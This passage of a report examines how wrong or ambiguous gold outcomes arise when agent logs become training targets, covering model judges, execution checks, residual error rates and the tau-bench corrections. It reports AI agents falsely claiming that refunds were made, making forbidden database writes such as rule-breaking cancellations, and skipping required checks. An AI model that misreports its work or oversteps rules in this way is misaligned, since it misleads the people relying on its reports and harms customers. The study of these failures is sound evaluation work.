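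In the headphones example, the method would correctly infer that the clerk had refunded the order. It would count the refund as a mistake only if the order was supposed to stay unchanged in the scenario's expected final state. In PayPal's scenarios, a person has worked out the expected final state beforehand, but a log records only what the clerk did.

### A consistent judge that misses forbidden changes

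*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared judges with a real final state on tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench. Two agent models worked repeatedly through 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks, producing 2,160 conversations. The benchmark's program scored each conversation against the gold outcome. A judge based on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, read the transcript and tool calls without seeing the gold outcome or the domain rules. It assessed each conversation twice.

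The judge gave the same verdict when rerun in 98.2% of conversations, but it agreed with the program's gold-state score in only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the program failed, and failed only 17 that the program passed.

These numbers don't show whether the gold outcome or the judge was wrong. If a gold outcome is mistaken, a judge that passes a different final state may be right. Im therefore had two people label 120 of the conversations without seeing the gold outcomes or any automatic verdict. They used the domain rules, the transcript and the tool calls to decide whether the agent had handled the request correctly, whether it had followed the rules, and whether it had been right to change the database or leave it alone.

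When weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations, the human labels for handling the request matched the gold-state score 81.8% of the time and the judge 58.4% of the time. The judge passed a mishandled request in 39.9% of all conversations and failed a well-handled one in 1.8%, so most of the original disagreement came from its leniency. The gold-state score failed a well-handled request in 11.2% of conversations. It failed 9 of the 55 labelled conversations that people found right on all three counts. Some of those 9 may have wrong or ambiguous targets, and the annotators may have missed mistakes in others.

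The human labelers also confirmed 11 forbidden writes, which are changes to the database that the agent should not have made, such as cancelling a reservation against the airline's rules. The judge passed all 11, with or without the rules in its prompt. When Im stopped shortening the transcripts, the judge passed 10 without the rules and 11 with them. A simple program caught all 11 by checking whether the database had changed in a task that called for no change. The program was certain to catch them all, because Im counted a write among the 11 only if the gold outcome contained no write. The judge's failure is more informative, because people who had not seen the gold outcome also objected to these writes.

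Im tried stronger judges on the labelled sample. For a developer selecting training targets, the important numbers are how many good and bad conversations each method would keep:

| Method | Fully correct conversations kept (of 55) | Conversations with a wrong decision about changing the database kept (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 54 | 47 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with rules | 55 | 46 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 | 19 |
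| GPT-5.6 Sol with rules | 15 | 2 |
| Gold-state score | 46 | 13 |

GPT-4.1 mini hardly filters. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger reasoning model, caught every forbidden write once it had the rules, but it also rejected 40 of the 55 correct conversations. Im calls this over-strict, which is fair if the aim is to measure how well an agent performs. A developer with plenty of logs might still accept losing those conversations, because 15 good conversations for every 2 bad ones is the best ratio in the table. However, the accepted conversations may be mostly simple requests, which would teach the agent little about difficult rules. The counts are small, and Im chose the sample partly by how the evaluators disagreed, so they can't be used as rates for ordinary logs.

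People also had trouble with the rules. The two annotators, Im and a colleague, agreed on whether the agent had handled the request correctly in 84% of conversations, but on whether it had complied with the rules in only 65%. They then decided to judge compliance by the state at the end of the conversation, and labelled it again. Raw agreement rose to 74%, but agreement corrected for chance hardly changed. They resolved the remaining differences by discussion, which affected 62 of the 120 conversations. In the main comparison, no automatic method matched the final compliance labels better than labelling every conversation "compliant".

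One reason for the judges' leniency is the way agents end a conversation. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 tau2-bench trajectories and found 616 failures in which the agent claimed success, for instance by announcing a refund that was not in the database. Advani tested whether five judge models, with several prompts, could tell such cases from real successes. Given one of each, even the best combination of model and prompt would rank the false success as more suspicious only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the judges the full task specification did not improve on this. Confident phrases such as "successfully" made judges more likely to regard a task as complete, whether or not it was. Checking the database would reveal that a refund was never made, but not that a recorded refund broke the rules.

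### Showing a judge the logged answer

Giving a judge a reference answer does not always make it more accurate. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) had six models judge sequences of tool calls with and without a correct reference, and compared their verdicts with a program's scores. On hard requests without a reference, all six agreed with the program 77% to 82% of the time, regardless of their size. But across all requests, the reference lowered agreement for two of the strongest judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 1.5 and 3.9 points. Judges may compare answers too strictly with the reference. *From Text to Voice* (2026) suggests this as a reason why its judges gave lower scores when they could see the gold tool call. Such strictness would penalise acceptable alternatives when the target is ambiguous.

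Logged outcomes carry a greater risk because the reference may itself be wrong. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested judges that check single values in tool calls, such as an order number. When the source of the correct value was visible, four judges ranked right values above wrong ones at least 92% of the time. The researchers then moved that source past the point where the judge's input was cut off and left a wrong value in view. The rate fell to between 40% and 49%, worse than guessing. In another test, they added passages from the history that contained the value under review. Three of the judges then accepted between 28 and 49 of 59 wrong values, while the fourth and largest accepted 2.

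A wrong label from an earlier reviewer can have a similar effect. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), a model's accuracy on 219 cases fell from 76% to 68% when its input included such a label along with other metadata.

Ma and colleagues reduced the problem by having a separate model produce the expected value from the full history before it received the proposed one. The judges then received this independent answer as their reference. In the test with the hidden source, they ranked right values above wrong ones more than 98% of the time.

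An annotator checking the headphones refund could work in the same sequence. They would read the request, the rules and the order as it stood before the clerk acted, write down the expected outcome, and only then look at what the clerk did. Ma and colleagues tested single values, so it is uncertain how well the method works for whole final states. The method also needs a complete record, since an annotator who cannot see a manager's approval would mark a correct refund as an error.

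## What replay, state comparison and tests can establish

An *execution check* is a program that replays actions, compares states or runs tests. It is fast and consistent, and Yao and colleagues chose one for tau-bench so that scoring would not depend on noisy human judgments. But it checks only what somebody has written into it. Replaying the clerk's late refund doesn't check it against the 30-day rule. A state comparison or a test can check that rule only if a person has first worked out what it requires.

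### Replaying the logged actions

To replay a log, a developer needs a copy of the starting state, the logged tool calls with their arguments, and working versions of the tools. A program then runs the calls in order. If s₀ is the starting state and w₁ to wₙ are the calls that change it, the program computes

sₙ = wₙ(… w₂(w₁(s₀)) …)

and compares sₙ with the final state in the log. This works only if the same call in the same state always has the same effect. In tau-bench it does, because each database tool is a deterministic Python function. In a live service, an item may have sold out since the original conversation, so a failed replay doesn't prove that the logged outcome was wrong.

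A successful replay proves that an agent with these tools can reach the outcome from the restored start. Replay also exposes some damaged records, such as a log with a missing refund call. But it doesn't show whether anybody should have made the calls, and the late headphones refund, for example, replays perfectly. Replay is especially weak at finding errors of judgment, because the logged calls already succeeded in the real system.

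### Rules that the tools enforce

Some tools return an error when a call would break a domain rule. If a tau-bench agent tries to charge a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error that the payment method was not found. Other rules hold only if the agent follows them. The airline's free baggage allowance depends on membership status and cabin class, but the agent enters the number of bags to charge for. The booking tool doesn't check that number against the allowance.

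Cancellations are riskier. According to *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), the airline rules in tau2-bench include two warnings that the booking system doesn't check whether a cancellation is allowed. An agent can therefore cancel a ticket against the rules, and the database will show an ordinary cancelled reservation. In *PolicyGuide*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) note a similar gap for the benchmark's telephone company. Its agents must confirm that a bill is overdue before requesting payment, but the tool doesn't check this.

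If the shop's refund tool had checked the delivery date, the clerk's call would have failed and the log would contain no late refund. The violations in a log are therefore mostly ones that the tools allowed, and the same tools will allow them again during replay. A developer has to add the missing checks to the copied tools before replay can catch them.

A stricter tool could enforce only some rules. Kang and colleagues sorted the 28 requirements in tau2-bench's retail rules by the evidence needed to check them. Fourteen depend only on facts in the database, such as whether an order is still pending or a gift card covers the price. Thirteen depend on the conversation, such as whether the customer confirmed the change, and one depends on both. The tool could in principle enforce the fourteen database rules, but the others also require the messages. The headphones rule needs only the delivery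 date and the refund date, so the shop could add it quite easily. The new check would also stop late refunds that a manager had approved by telephone, so a person would have to review those.

### Comparing final states

A state comparison checks whether two final states agree on specified fields, such as the order's status, the amount refunded and the card. Whether a match is evidence of a correct outcome depends on where the reference state came from. If a developer compares a replayed log with the log's own ending, a match only confirms that the replay reproduced that ending. A match with an expected state that an annotator wrote independently is evidence of correctness, though its strength depends on the quality of the annotator's work.

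The reward in tau-bench combines a state comparison with a check on what the agent told the customer:

r = r_action × r_output, with r equal to 0 or 1.

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the one that the gold actions produce. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information. If either factor is 0, the reward is 0. In the task with the water bottle, the only permitted change is to return the bottle and refund the right card. The customer also wants to know how much each option would save, so the strings "54.04" and "41.64" must appear in the agent's messages. A string search can't detect false statements elsewhere in the messages, so an agent could give both amounts correctly and still misdescribe the shop's rules.

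Yao and colleagues point out that a reward of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for success. Their example is an agent that returns an item without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the rules require. The final database is the same with or without the confirmation. In the replay formula, sₙ depends only on the starting state and the calls that change it, so lookups and messages don't affect it. Comparing the same states in more detail can't recover them.

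Even as a necessary condition, the reward holds only for gold outcomes that are neither wrong nor ambiguous.

A developer can compare the state-changing calls instead of the final states. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* counts a run as wrongful if it makes any such call outside the gold list, with calls matched by tool name and arguments. This would catch an agent that makes a forbidden change and then undoes it, which a comparison of final states would miss. But it would penalise an agent that reaches the right state by a different set of calls, and it still doesn't record whether the customer agreed.

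### Reaching the right state while breaking a rule

Suppose a customer wants to cancel a flight and says they booked it this morning. The airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and the agent cancels without looking up the reservation. If the customer is telling the truth, the final database is correct. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) calls this a near miss because the agent skipped a required check and got the right result by luck.

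To find near misses, they used an existing system that turns written rules into small programs, with one set for each tool that changes the database. For every call to one of these tools, they executed the relevant programs and noted which facts the programs needed to look up. They searched the earlier part of the run for the same lookup, or another that returned the same information. If they found neither, they counted the call as a near miss. They tested six models on the 50 airline tasks in a corrected version of tau2-bench, with four attempts at each task.

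Near misses occurred in 8% to 17% of the runs that contained a state-changing call, or in 4% to 8.5% of all runs. The runs with a state-changing call include some that failed. Qwen2.5-72b made such calls in 144 of its 200 runs, but only about 78 runs reached the gold state. Its roughly 12 near misses are therefore 8% of the runs with a state-changing call but at least 15% of the successful runs.

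The measured rate of near misses also depends on the detector. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand and found near misses in 7% of them for each of two agents. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched these labels completely. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex gave rates of 17% and 20%, because it often failed to find lookups that the agent had made. The choice of tools affected the rate as well. The lookup that agents skipped most often was a flight-status tool, which Rabinovich and colleagues had added to the benchmark so that agents could check every rule. Their method did give credit for equivalent information from other tools, such as a flight search.

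Later studies used other definitions. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) counted individual calls instead of runs, and only on tasks that require a change to the database. *PolicyGuide*, by the same researchers, counted only successful calls in passing runs. This is probably why the figure for GPT-5.4 on airline tasks is 33.8% in *PolicyGuard* and 25.4% in *PolicyGuide*. The researchers also wrote a stricter checklist for telephone support, which covers identification, diagnosis before repair, consent, the order of the repairs and a final test.

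In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) checked more than database changes. They gave GPT-5 the domain rules, the task's gold information and the full transcript, and asked it to judge, among other things, whether the agent had obeyed the rules, described them accurately, reported data faithfully and respected the customer's wishes. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) use the broadest definition. Their tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to extract rules from the agent's instructions and check a run against them.

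| Study and setting | What counts as a fault | How often it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Rabinovich and colleagues, airline | Missing lookup before a change | 8–17% of runs with a state-changing call |
| Kang and colleagues, *PolicyGuard*, airline | Missing lookup before a change | 14.7–33.8% of state-changing calls |
| Kang and colleagues, *PolicyGuide*, GPT-5.4 | Missing lookup before a change | Airline 25.4%, retail 47.6%, telephone 0% of state-changing calls in passing runs |
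| Kang and colleagues, *PolicyGuide*, telephone | Any missing or misplaced step on the checklist | 65% of passing runs |
| Cao and colleagues, airline and retail | Any serious fault in actions, statements or service | 27–78% of passing runs |

The telephone results depend heavily on the definition used. Counting missing lookups gave a rate of 0%, because that method couldn't represent what the customer had said or the order of steps on the customer's own phone. Kang and colleagues warn against reading the zero as evidence that the agents followed procedure. With their checklist, only 28 of the 79 passing runs met every requirement. The agents still met 86% of the individual requirements in those runs, so many of the failures may have come from one or two missed steps in a long procedure.

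The broader definitions include faults that a shop might tolerate. In one AgentPex example, a customer asks an airline agent to cancel two duplicate bookings, and the agent reaches the correct final state. AgentPex still flags the agent, among other faults, for commenting that the itinerary "now makes more sense" and for not looking up the bookings again after cancelling them. The airline's rules forbid subjective comments, but the requirement for a second lookup comes from a plan the checking model produced. Cao and colleagues' estimate also relies on a model judge, GPT-5, which was one of the three agents assessed.

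*LEANGUARD* (2026) reports a narrower count. It used a model judge to look for tool calls that broke the rules and took effect, and the judge flagged 9.7% of tau2-bench runs by agents without a safeguard. That figure covers both failed and successful runs, so it doesn't show how many violations passed the benchmark's own scoring.

A near miss is still a correct target, because its final state matches a gold outcome that people prepared separately. The same kind of mistake can produce a wrong target in logs, where no such outcome exists. A clerk who never looks up delivery dates will correctly refund headphones that arrived 12 days ago and wrongly refund those that arrived 41 days ago. The tool calls look the same in both conversations, and both replay without error.

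### Running tests on code

Execution checks for code usually use tests, which run the changed program on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected values. A pass proves that the program gives the expected results for those inputs. It is not direct evidence that the program works on other inputs, or that the code is readable and follows the project's conventions.

When a developer builds a training task from a past code change, the tests often come from that same change, so the recorded code is almost certain to pass them. If the programmer misunderstood the request, they may have written the misunderstanding into both the code and the tests. Tests written for one specific change can also be too strict as a general standard, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes. A correct alternative then fails, much as store credit fails when the program accepts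 only a card refund.

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR measured how often code that passes the tests would satisfy a project's maintainers. The study uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported problems from 12 open-source projects, each with the developers' own fix and tests for it. Four active maintainers from three of the projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 patches written by AI agents for 95 problems. They decided whether to accept each patch or request changes, and weren't told whether a person or an AI had written it. The main analysis covers patches that had passed the tests.

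The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged months or years before, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches were accepted on 34% of problems would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower under the maintainers' decisions than under the tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

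Some rejected patches did not fix the reported problem, and others fixed it but broke other code. Many had poor style or ignored the project's standards. A patch that leaves the bug in place is a wrong gold outcome under almost any standard, but poor style makes a patch wrong only if the task's rules include code quality. Claude Opus 4 had only a few more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on many problems where the older model had failed the tests, reviewers objected only to the quality of the newer model's code.

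METR also checked whether the tests had rejected valid patches. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found valid patches for only one problem. In this sample, failing results were much more reliable than passing ones.

These results have limits. The agents had one attempt and could not respond to review, whereas human contributors normally can. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do considerably better. The maintainers worked without their projects' usual automated checks, although METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to overlook any lack of new tests in the patches, which favoured the agents.

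The 68% figure for human fixes is especially relevant to training on past outcomes, because those fixes had passed both the tests and an earlier review. On average, the reviewers judged the human fixes to be 90% of the way to an acceptable change, and they put about 85% of them at 80% or more, so the remaining 32% were not necessarily wrong. Much of the disagreement was probably about details on which maintainers differ, or standards that had changed since the original merge. A developer who stored these fixes as gold outcomes would have mostly sound code, but a reward that required an agent to reproduce them exactly would also teach choices that another maintainer would have sent back.

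## How many wrong targets remain after checking

A logged outcome can pass user acceptance, annotation and execution checks and still be wrong. The *residual error rate* is the share of gold outcomes that are wrong after all these checks. A developer can estimate it from the error rate in the logs and the rates at which each check passes right and wrong outcomes.

### From pass rates to a residual error rate

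The formula for user acceptance extends to several checks. Let e be the share of logged outcomes that is wrong, and let check i pass right outcomes at rate aᵢ and wrong ones at rate bᵢ. An outcome becomes a gold outcome only if it passes every check. If the checks are independent, passing one check does not change a wrong outcome's chance of passing the next, and the same holds for right outcomes. The pass rates then multiply. Wrong survivors make up e·∏bᵢ of the original logs and right survivors (1 − e)·∏aᵢ, so

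residual error rate = e·∏bᵢ / (e·∏bᵢ + (1 − e)·∏aᵢ)

The following example is illustrative, with invented rates. It starts with 1,000 logged outcomes, of which 200 are wrong (e = 0.20).

| Check | Passes right outcomes | Passes wrong outcomes | Right outcomes left | Wrong outcomes left | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| User acceptance | 0.90 | 0.60 | 720 | 120 | 14.3% |
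| Annotation | 0.95 | 0.30 | 684 | 36 | 5.0% |
| Execution | 0.98 | 0.80 | 670 | 29 | 4.1% |

Each check multiplies the ratio of wrong to right outcomes by bᵢ/aᵢ. Annotation cuts it the most here, by about two thirds, while execution cuts it by less than a fifth. The starting error rate matters as much as the checks. With the same three checks, 0.9% of the gold outcomes would be wrong if e were 0.05, and 10.3% if e were 0.40.

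### Which rates researchers have measured

Researchers have measured pass rates for single checks, mostly on benchmarks, where a prepared answer shows which outcomes are right. For user acceptance, *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) had three people rate 150 customer-service conversations from tau2-bench without knowing whether the agent had succeeded. The panel was satisfied with 40 conversations, but the agent had failed in 23 of them (57.5%). The failure rate in the whole sample was practically the same, at 57.3%, so the panel's satisfaction was no evidence of success. The raters read transcripts of simulated customers, and real customers may notice more. But if acceptance were equally uninformative in the example above, the residual error rate would be 6.1%.

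Jin and Zhu's audit of SQL annotations allows a rough estimate of how many errors remain after checking. Their audit agent correctly flagged 228 of the 263 faulty BIRD examples, missing 35, and wrongly flagged 46 sound ones. The human experts at Arcwise had found 161 of the 263, missing 102.

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested checking by execution on 146 tau2-bench tasks. It took the correct actions for each task and damaged them slightly, by skipping a step or changing one argument to a neighbouring value. The benchmark's program caught every damaged run on 89 tasks, but only 53% on average on another 33. The other 24 tasks require no change to the database, so an agent that does nothing also passes the state comparison.

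| Check | Right outcomes passed | Wrong outcomes passed |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction of three raters (Bodhwani and colleagues) | 27% | 27% |
| Arcwise's SQL experts (Jin and Zhu) | not reported | 39% |
| SQL audit agent (Jin and Zhu) | about 80% | 13% |
| tau2-bench's program, on the 122 tasks that require a change (Zhang and colleagues, *Veritas*) | 100% | about 13% |

The last row doesn't apply to raw logs, which lack a separately written gold outcome, so the example assumes that execution passes 80% of wrong outcomes. A developer also can't safely borrow a rate from a similar check elsewhere. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, found that whether a check errs by accepting or by rejecting depends on what it tests and who built it. Unit tests usually err by accepting, but one set of tests written by language models was defective 62% of the time and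 rejected the correct patch.

A developer can also measure the residual error rate directly by rechecking a sample of what passed. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a set of training tasks built from past code changes, for tests that reject correct fixes. Of 79 randomly sampled tasks that the audit had cleared, 2 still had such a test. No published study appears to have put one set of customer-service logs through all three checks, so e and the combined pass rates for such logs remain assumptions. The formula also assumes independence, and there is much better evidence about that assumption.

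### When checks miss the same errors

Suppose the annotators in the example can see that the customer was satisfied. They check less carefully and pass 60% of the wrong outcomes instead of 30%. They check the same number of outcomes, but the residual error rate rises from 4.1% to 7.9%.

In general, the chance that a wrong outcome passes two checks is the first check's pass rate for wrong outcomes times the second's pass rate for the wrong outcomes that passed the first. This equals b₁b₂ + c, where b₁ and b₂ are each check's pass rate for all wrong outcomes and c is the covariance between their mistakes. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs* uses the same covariance correction to combine two tests for a sheep disease.

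Checkers who never communicate can still miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Let θ be the chance that a checker misses a particular error. Two similar checkers working separately both miss it with probability θ². Averaged over all errors, this equals the square of the average θ plus the variance of θ. If half the errors have θ = 0.05 and half have θ = 0.55, each checker misses 30% of errors. About 15% of errors get past both checkers, compared with 9% if their misses were independent across all errors.

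In 1984, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs separately from one specification, and the researchers ran each program on a million test cases. Every program was correct more than 99% of the time. Yet several programs failed on the same input far more often than independence predicts, and on some inputs eight failed together. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, regarded the assumption of independence as untenable and considered the actual dependence hard to assess.

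Model judges have the same problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measures the correlation ρ between the errors of n judges and uses it to calculate the equivalent number of independent judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Ten judges based on small open models had an average correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and were equivalent to about 1.4. This number measures how much independent evidence the votes provide, not how accurate the majority is. The three strong judges' majority vote was more accurate than that of a mixed group of eleven judges equivalent to 3.8 independent ones.

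When every checker disagrees with a label, the label may be wrong. In *Taxi* (2026), four AI agents reviewed the same 2,737 warnings from security scanners. All four disagreed with the label on 574 of them, while about 120 would be expected if their errors were independent. Nearly half of the 574 came from one code repository, where most warnings are labeled false alarms even though the code the agents cited looks exploitable. Without that repository, the count was still 309, compared with about 65 expected.

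Adding a checker that misses the same errors can even raise the residual error rate. If a second annotator in the original example passes all the wrong outcomes that the first one passed, and also rejects 5% of the right ones, the rate rises from 4.1% to 4.3%. A checker that interprets the task as the agent did comes close to this. In *StateAct* (2026), a system for operating computer applications, the built-in checker passed 28 of 29 successful results but rejected only 8 of 76 imperfect ones, mostly because it interpreted the source material as the agent had. Using a different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a judge built in another way. A checker with different information, such as an annotator who looks up the delivery date, has a better chance of catching the errors.

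The overlap between two checks can be used to estimate how many errors both missed, but only if the checks are independent. Jin and Zhu's agent found 138 of Arcwise's 161 errors, or 86%. If it found the same share of all errors, the 228 it found imply a total of about 266. The auditors reached 263 after searching further, which is close to that estimate. But both totals would leave out any error that neither the agent nor any person could recognise.

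### Which kinds of error survive

An average pass rate can hide large differences between kinds of error. Suppose the 200 wrong outcomes consist of 50 each of four kinds:

- a wrong value, such as a refund of the wrong amount;
- a forbidden action, such as the late headphones refund;
- an omitted action, such as a promised refund that the clerk never made;
- an outdated circumstance, such as a refund that was correct under last year's 60-day limit but conflicts with the 30-day limit in the task.

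The pass rates below are again invented, but their averages are the same as before: 0.60, 0.30 and 0.80.

| Kind of error | Passes acceptance | Passes annotation | Passes execution | Left of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Forbidden action | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 22.5 |
| Omitted action | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| Outdated circumstance | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 20.3 |

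About 45 wrong outcomes remain, a residual error rate of 6.3%, compared with 29 when every kind of error had the average rates. Forbidden actions and outdated circumstances account for 43 of the 45. This pattern is plausible, because customers complain about a missing refund but not about a generous one, and the crowdworkers who checked greenhouse gas figures missed most rule violations.

If the annotators never compare the delivery date with the rule, they pass every forbidden late refund. The checks then keep 90% of these refunds but only 84% of the correct outcomes, so the late refunds' share of the data grows from 5.0% to 6.1%.

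Programs can be very good at catching errors that their designers anticipated. *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark for editing documents, planted 180 errors in finished files, and its programs caught 174, including all 36 deleted files and 35 of 36 mistakes in the requested content. A test with planted errors can't measure how well a program catches the kinds of errors that nobody thought to plant.

### Keeping only the tasks a model can solve

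Some developers also run a model on each task and drop the tasks it never solves, which works as a fourth check. This keeps the correct targets that the model can reach, but it also keeps a wrong target if the model makes the recorded mistake itself.

Suppose the model reaches 70% of the right targets that remain in the first example. If it repeats only 10% of the recorded mistakes, the residual error rate falls from 4.1% to 0.6%. If it tends to misread dates as the clerk did and repeats 90% of the mistakes, the rate rises to 5.2%. In both cases, the filter discards 30% of the right targets, mostly those that are difficult for the model and that it could learn most from.

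Models tend to share mistakes. When two models on one leaderboard both erred, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, according to *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree on wrong answers more often. The questions were mostly multiple-choice, with few wrong answers to choose from. A database can be wrong in far more ways, although for a late refund the main choice is still between paying and refusing.

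A task's difficulty also doesn't reliably show whether it is sound. *FLAMES* (2025) applied a published filter for unsolvable problems to 500 genuine mathematics problems. The filter rejected 30% of them, including about half of the hardest level. But in *SPARQ* (2025), which generated its problems with a model, the harder ones were more likely to be invalid. The SWE-Gym audit found both sound and faulty tasks among the unsolved ones. In a sample of 512 tasks, the model never solved 77, and 57 of those had a test that rejects correct fixes. Dropping all 77 would remove those 57 faulty tasks but keep another 85 faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved.

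### Ambiguous targets

An ambiguous target is an acceptable outcome, so even perfect checks would pass it, but a correct agent can still be marked wrong for reaching a different acceptable outcome. Suppose a task has m acceptable final states and the developer stores one. A correct agent that chooses evenly among them reaches the stored one with probability 1/m. If the agent can give either a card refund or store credit, it scores 50%. If the task contains three independent two-way choices like this, m is 8 and the score is 12.5%. The score is lower still under pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts, which for this agent is (1/m)^k. With two acceptable states and four attempts, that is about 6%.

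When more than one choice is correct but the choices are not equally common in the logs, an agent scores higher by always making the most common one. Suppose clerks refunded the card in 80% of such cases and gave store credit in 20%. Two agents that are right every time can then get different scores. One that always refunds the card scores 80%, while one that chooses in the clerks' proportions scores 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%.

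The two kinds of target noise add up. If 4.1% of the gold outcomes are wrong, as in the first example, and a fifth of the correct ones have one equally good alternative, a flawless agent that chooses evenly between the two options would score about 86%, while an agent that reproduced every recorded outcome, including the mistakes, would score 100%.

Nobody seems to have measured m for logged customer-service outcomes, but there is evidence that strict scoring rejects good work. On web tasks in *AgentRewardBench* (2025), the benchmarks' rule-based programs recognised only 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful, partly because the programs required exact wording. In the SWE-Gym audit, 55% of the tasks judged had a test that rejects correct fixes. One task is to add a warning whose text isn't given, but the hidden test requires the original developers' sentence word for word. In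 one group of eight attempts, all eight added a warning. Two reproduced the sentence and passed, while four failed only because their wording differed.

One remedy is to add the missing requirement to the request. When the auditors did this for another task, the model's successes in eight attempts rose from zero to seven. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, instead includes only tasks with a single correct final state. That removes the scoring problem, but an agent trained only on such tasks would get no practice with requests that have several defensible resolutions.

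## The corrections to tau-bench

Tau-bench is the best-documented case of wrong and ambiguous gold outcomes in customer service, because several teams have checked the same tasks and published their findings. Its shop and airline are synthetic. Language models helped generate the customers, orders and reservations, and people wrote the gold actions. The errors therefore come from annotators rather than clerks, but a clerk could make many of them, such as paying compensation that the rules don't allow. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, has since added a reinforcement-learning interface to its software, so a wrong gold outcome can also become a wrong reward in training.

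### The versions from 2024 to 2026

Sierra released the first version of tau-bench in June 2024. A year later, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added tasks set at a telephone company, where the simulated customers have their own tools, such as a switch for airplane mode. A program builds these tasks by combining prepared faults with their repairs. It then confirms that the phone works once all the repairs have been made, and not before.

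Barres and colleagues also reviewed the older tasks. They ran a simulated conversation for each task and stepped in when the agent or the simulated customer made a mistake that would have ended the conversation early. They then rewrote instructions that were too vague, too restrictive or compatible with several solutions.

The next audit came from Amazon in December 2025. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) mainly proposed a safeguard that makes an agent ask the customer before it changes the database. They also reviewed every retail and airline task by hand, corrected gold actions, expanded the customers' instructions and released the result as tau-Bench Verified. They write that Sierra had not updated these two domains in tau2-bench, which is hard to reconcile with the review that Barres and colleagues describe. Perhaps that review mostly changed instructions, while Amazon also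 checked the gold actions against the rules.

Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) runs many agents on shared benchmarks. In February 2026, it simply removed the doubtful airline tasks and kept the other 26, according to HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

Sierra's own corrections followed in March 2026 with tau3-bench, which also added voice conversations and banking tasks. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* credits many of the fixes to Amazon's audit and others to outside contributors, including several from Anthropic. By accepting them, Sierra acknowledged that its 2025 review had missed errors. Sierra gives no total, but EvalScope's *tau3 bench*, the documentation of a separate evaluation toolkit, reports more than 75 fixes. The number of faulty tasks may be lower, since one task may have needed several fixes. Sierra lists fixes to the airline, retail and telephone tasks, while EvalScope lists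 airline, retail and banking.

Amazon and Anthropic both develop models that others test on this benchmark, and a developer has more reason to investigate a task its model fails than one it passes. Investigating failures is useful for finding gold outcomes that cause good work to be marked wrong, but less useful for finding mistakes that the models share with the annotators.

### Old and new gold actions

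Amazon's list contains 24 airline corrections and 18 retail corrections, each with the old gold actions, the new ones and a reason. Its numbers refer to places in the list, not to the benchmark's task numbers. These six corrections show the range:

| Case | Old gold actions | New gold actions |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed flight, customer keeps the booking | Send a $150 certificate | Look up the customer and the booking, change nothing |
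| Exchange for the cheapest version | Exchange item 8069050545 for item 8069050545 | Exchange it for item 3609437808 |
| Party split over several bookings | Book for Aarav Sanchez and Evelyn Wilson | Book for Raj Sanchez and Liam Wilson |
| New one-person booking | No checked bags | No checked bags or three |
| Switch to another airport | Change the flights and add a paid bag | Cancel, book again and add a free bag |
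| Cancellation supposedly approved by phone | Look up the booking, change nothing | Look up the booking and cancel it |

The certificate is the closest parallel to the late headphones refund. A customer complained about a delay but did not want to change or cancel the trip. The airline's rules allow a certificate for a delay only after the agent has changed or cancelled the reservation, and they forbid compensation for reasons they don't list. The amount looks normal because the rules set it at $50 per passenger, so $150 would be right for a party of three that did cancel. A reviewer who checked only the arithmetic could easily have approved it. Cuadron and colleagues removed a $50 certificate from another task for the same reason.

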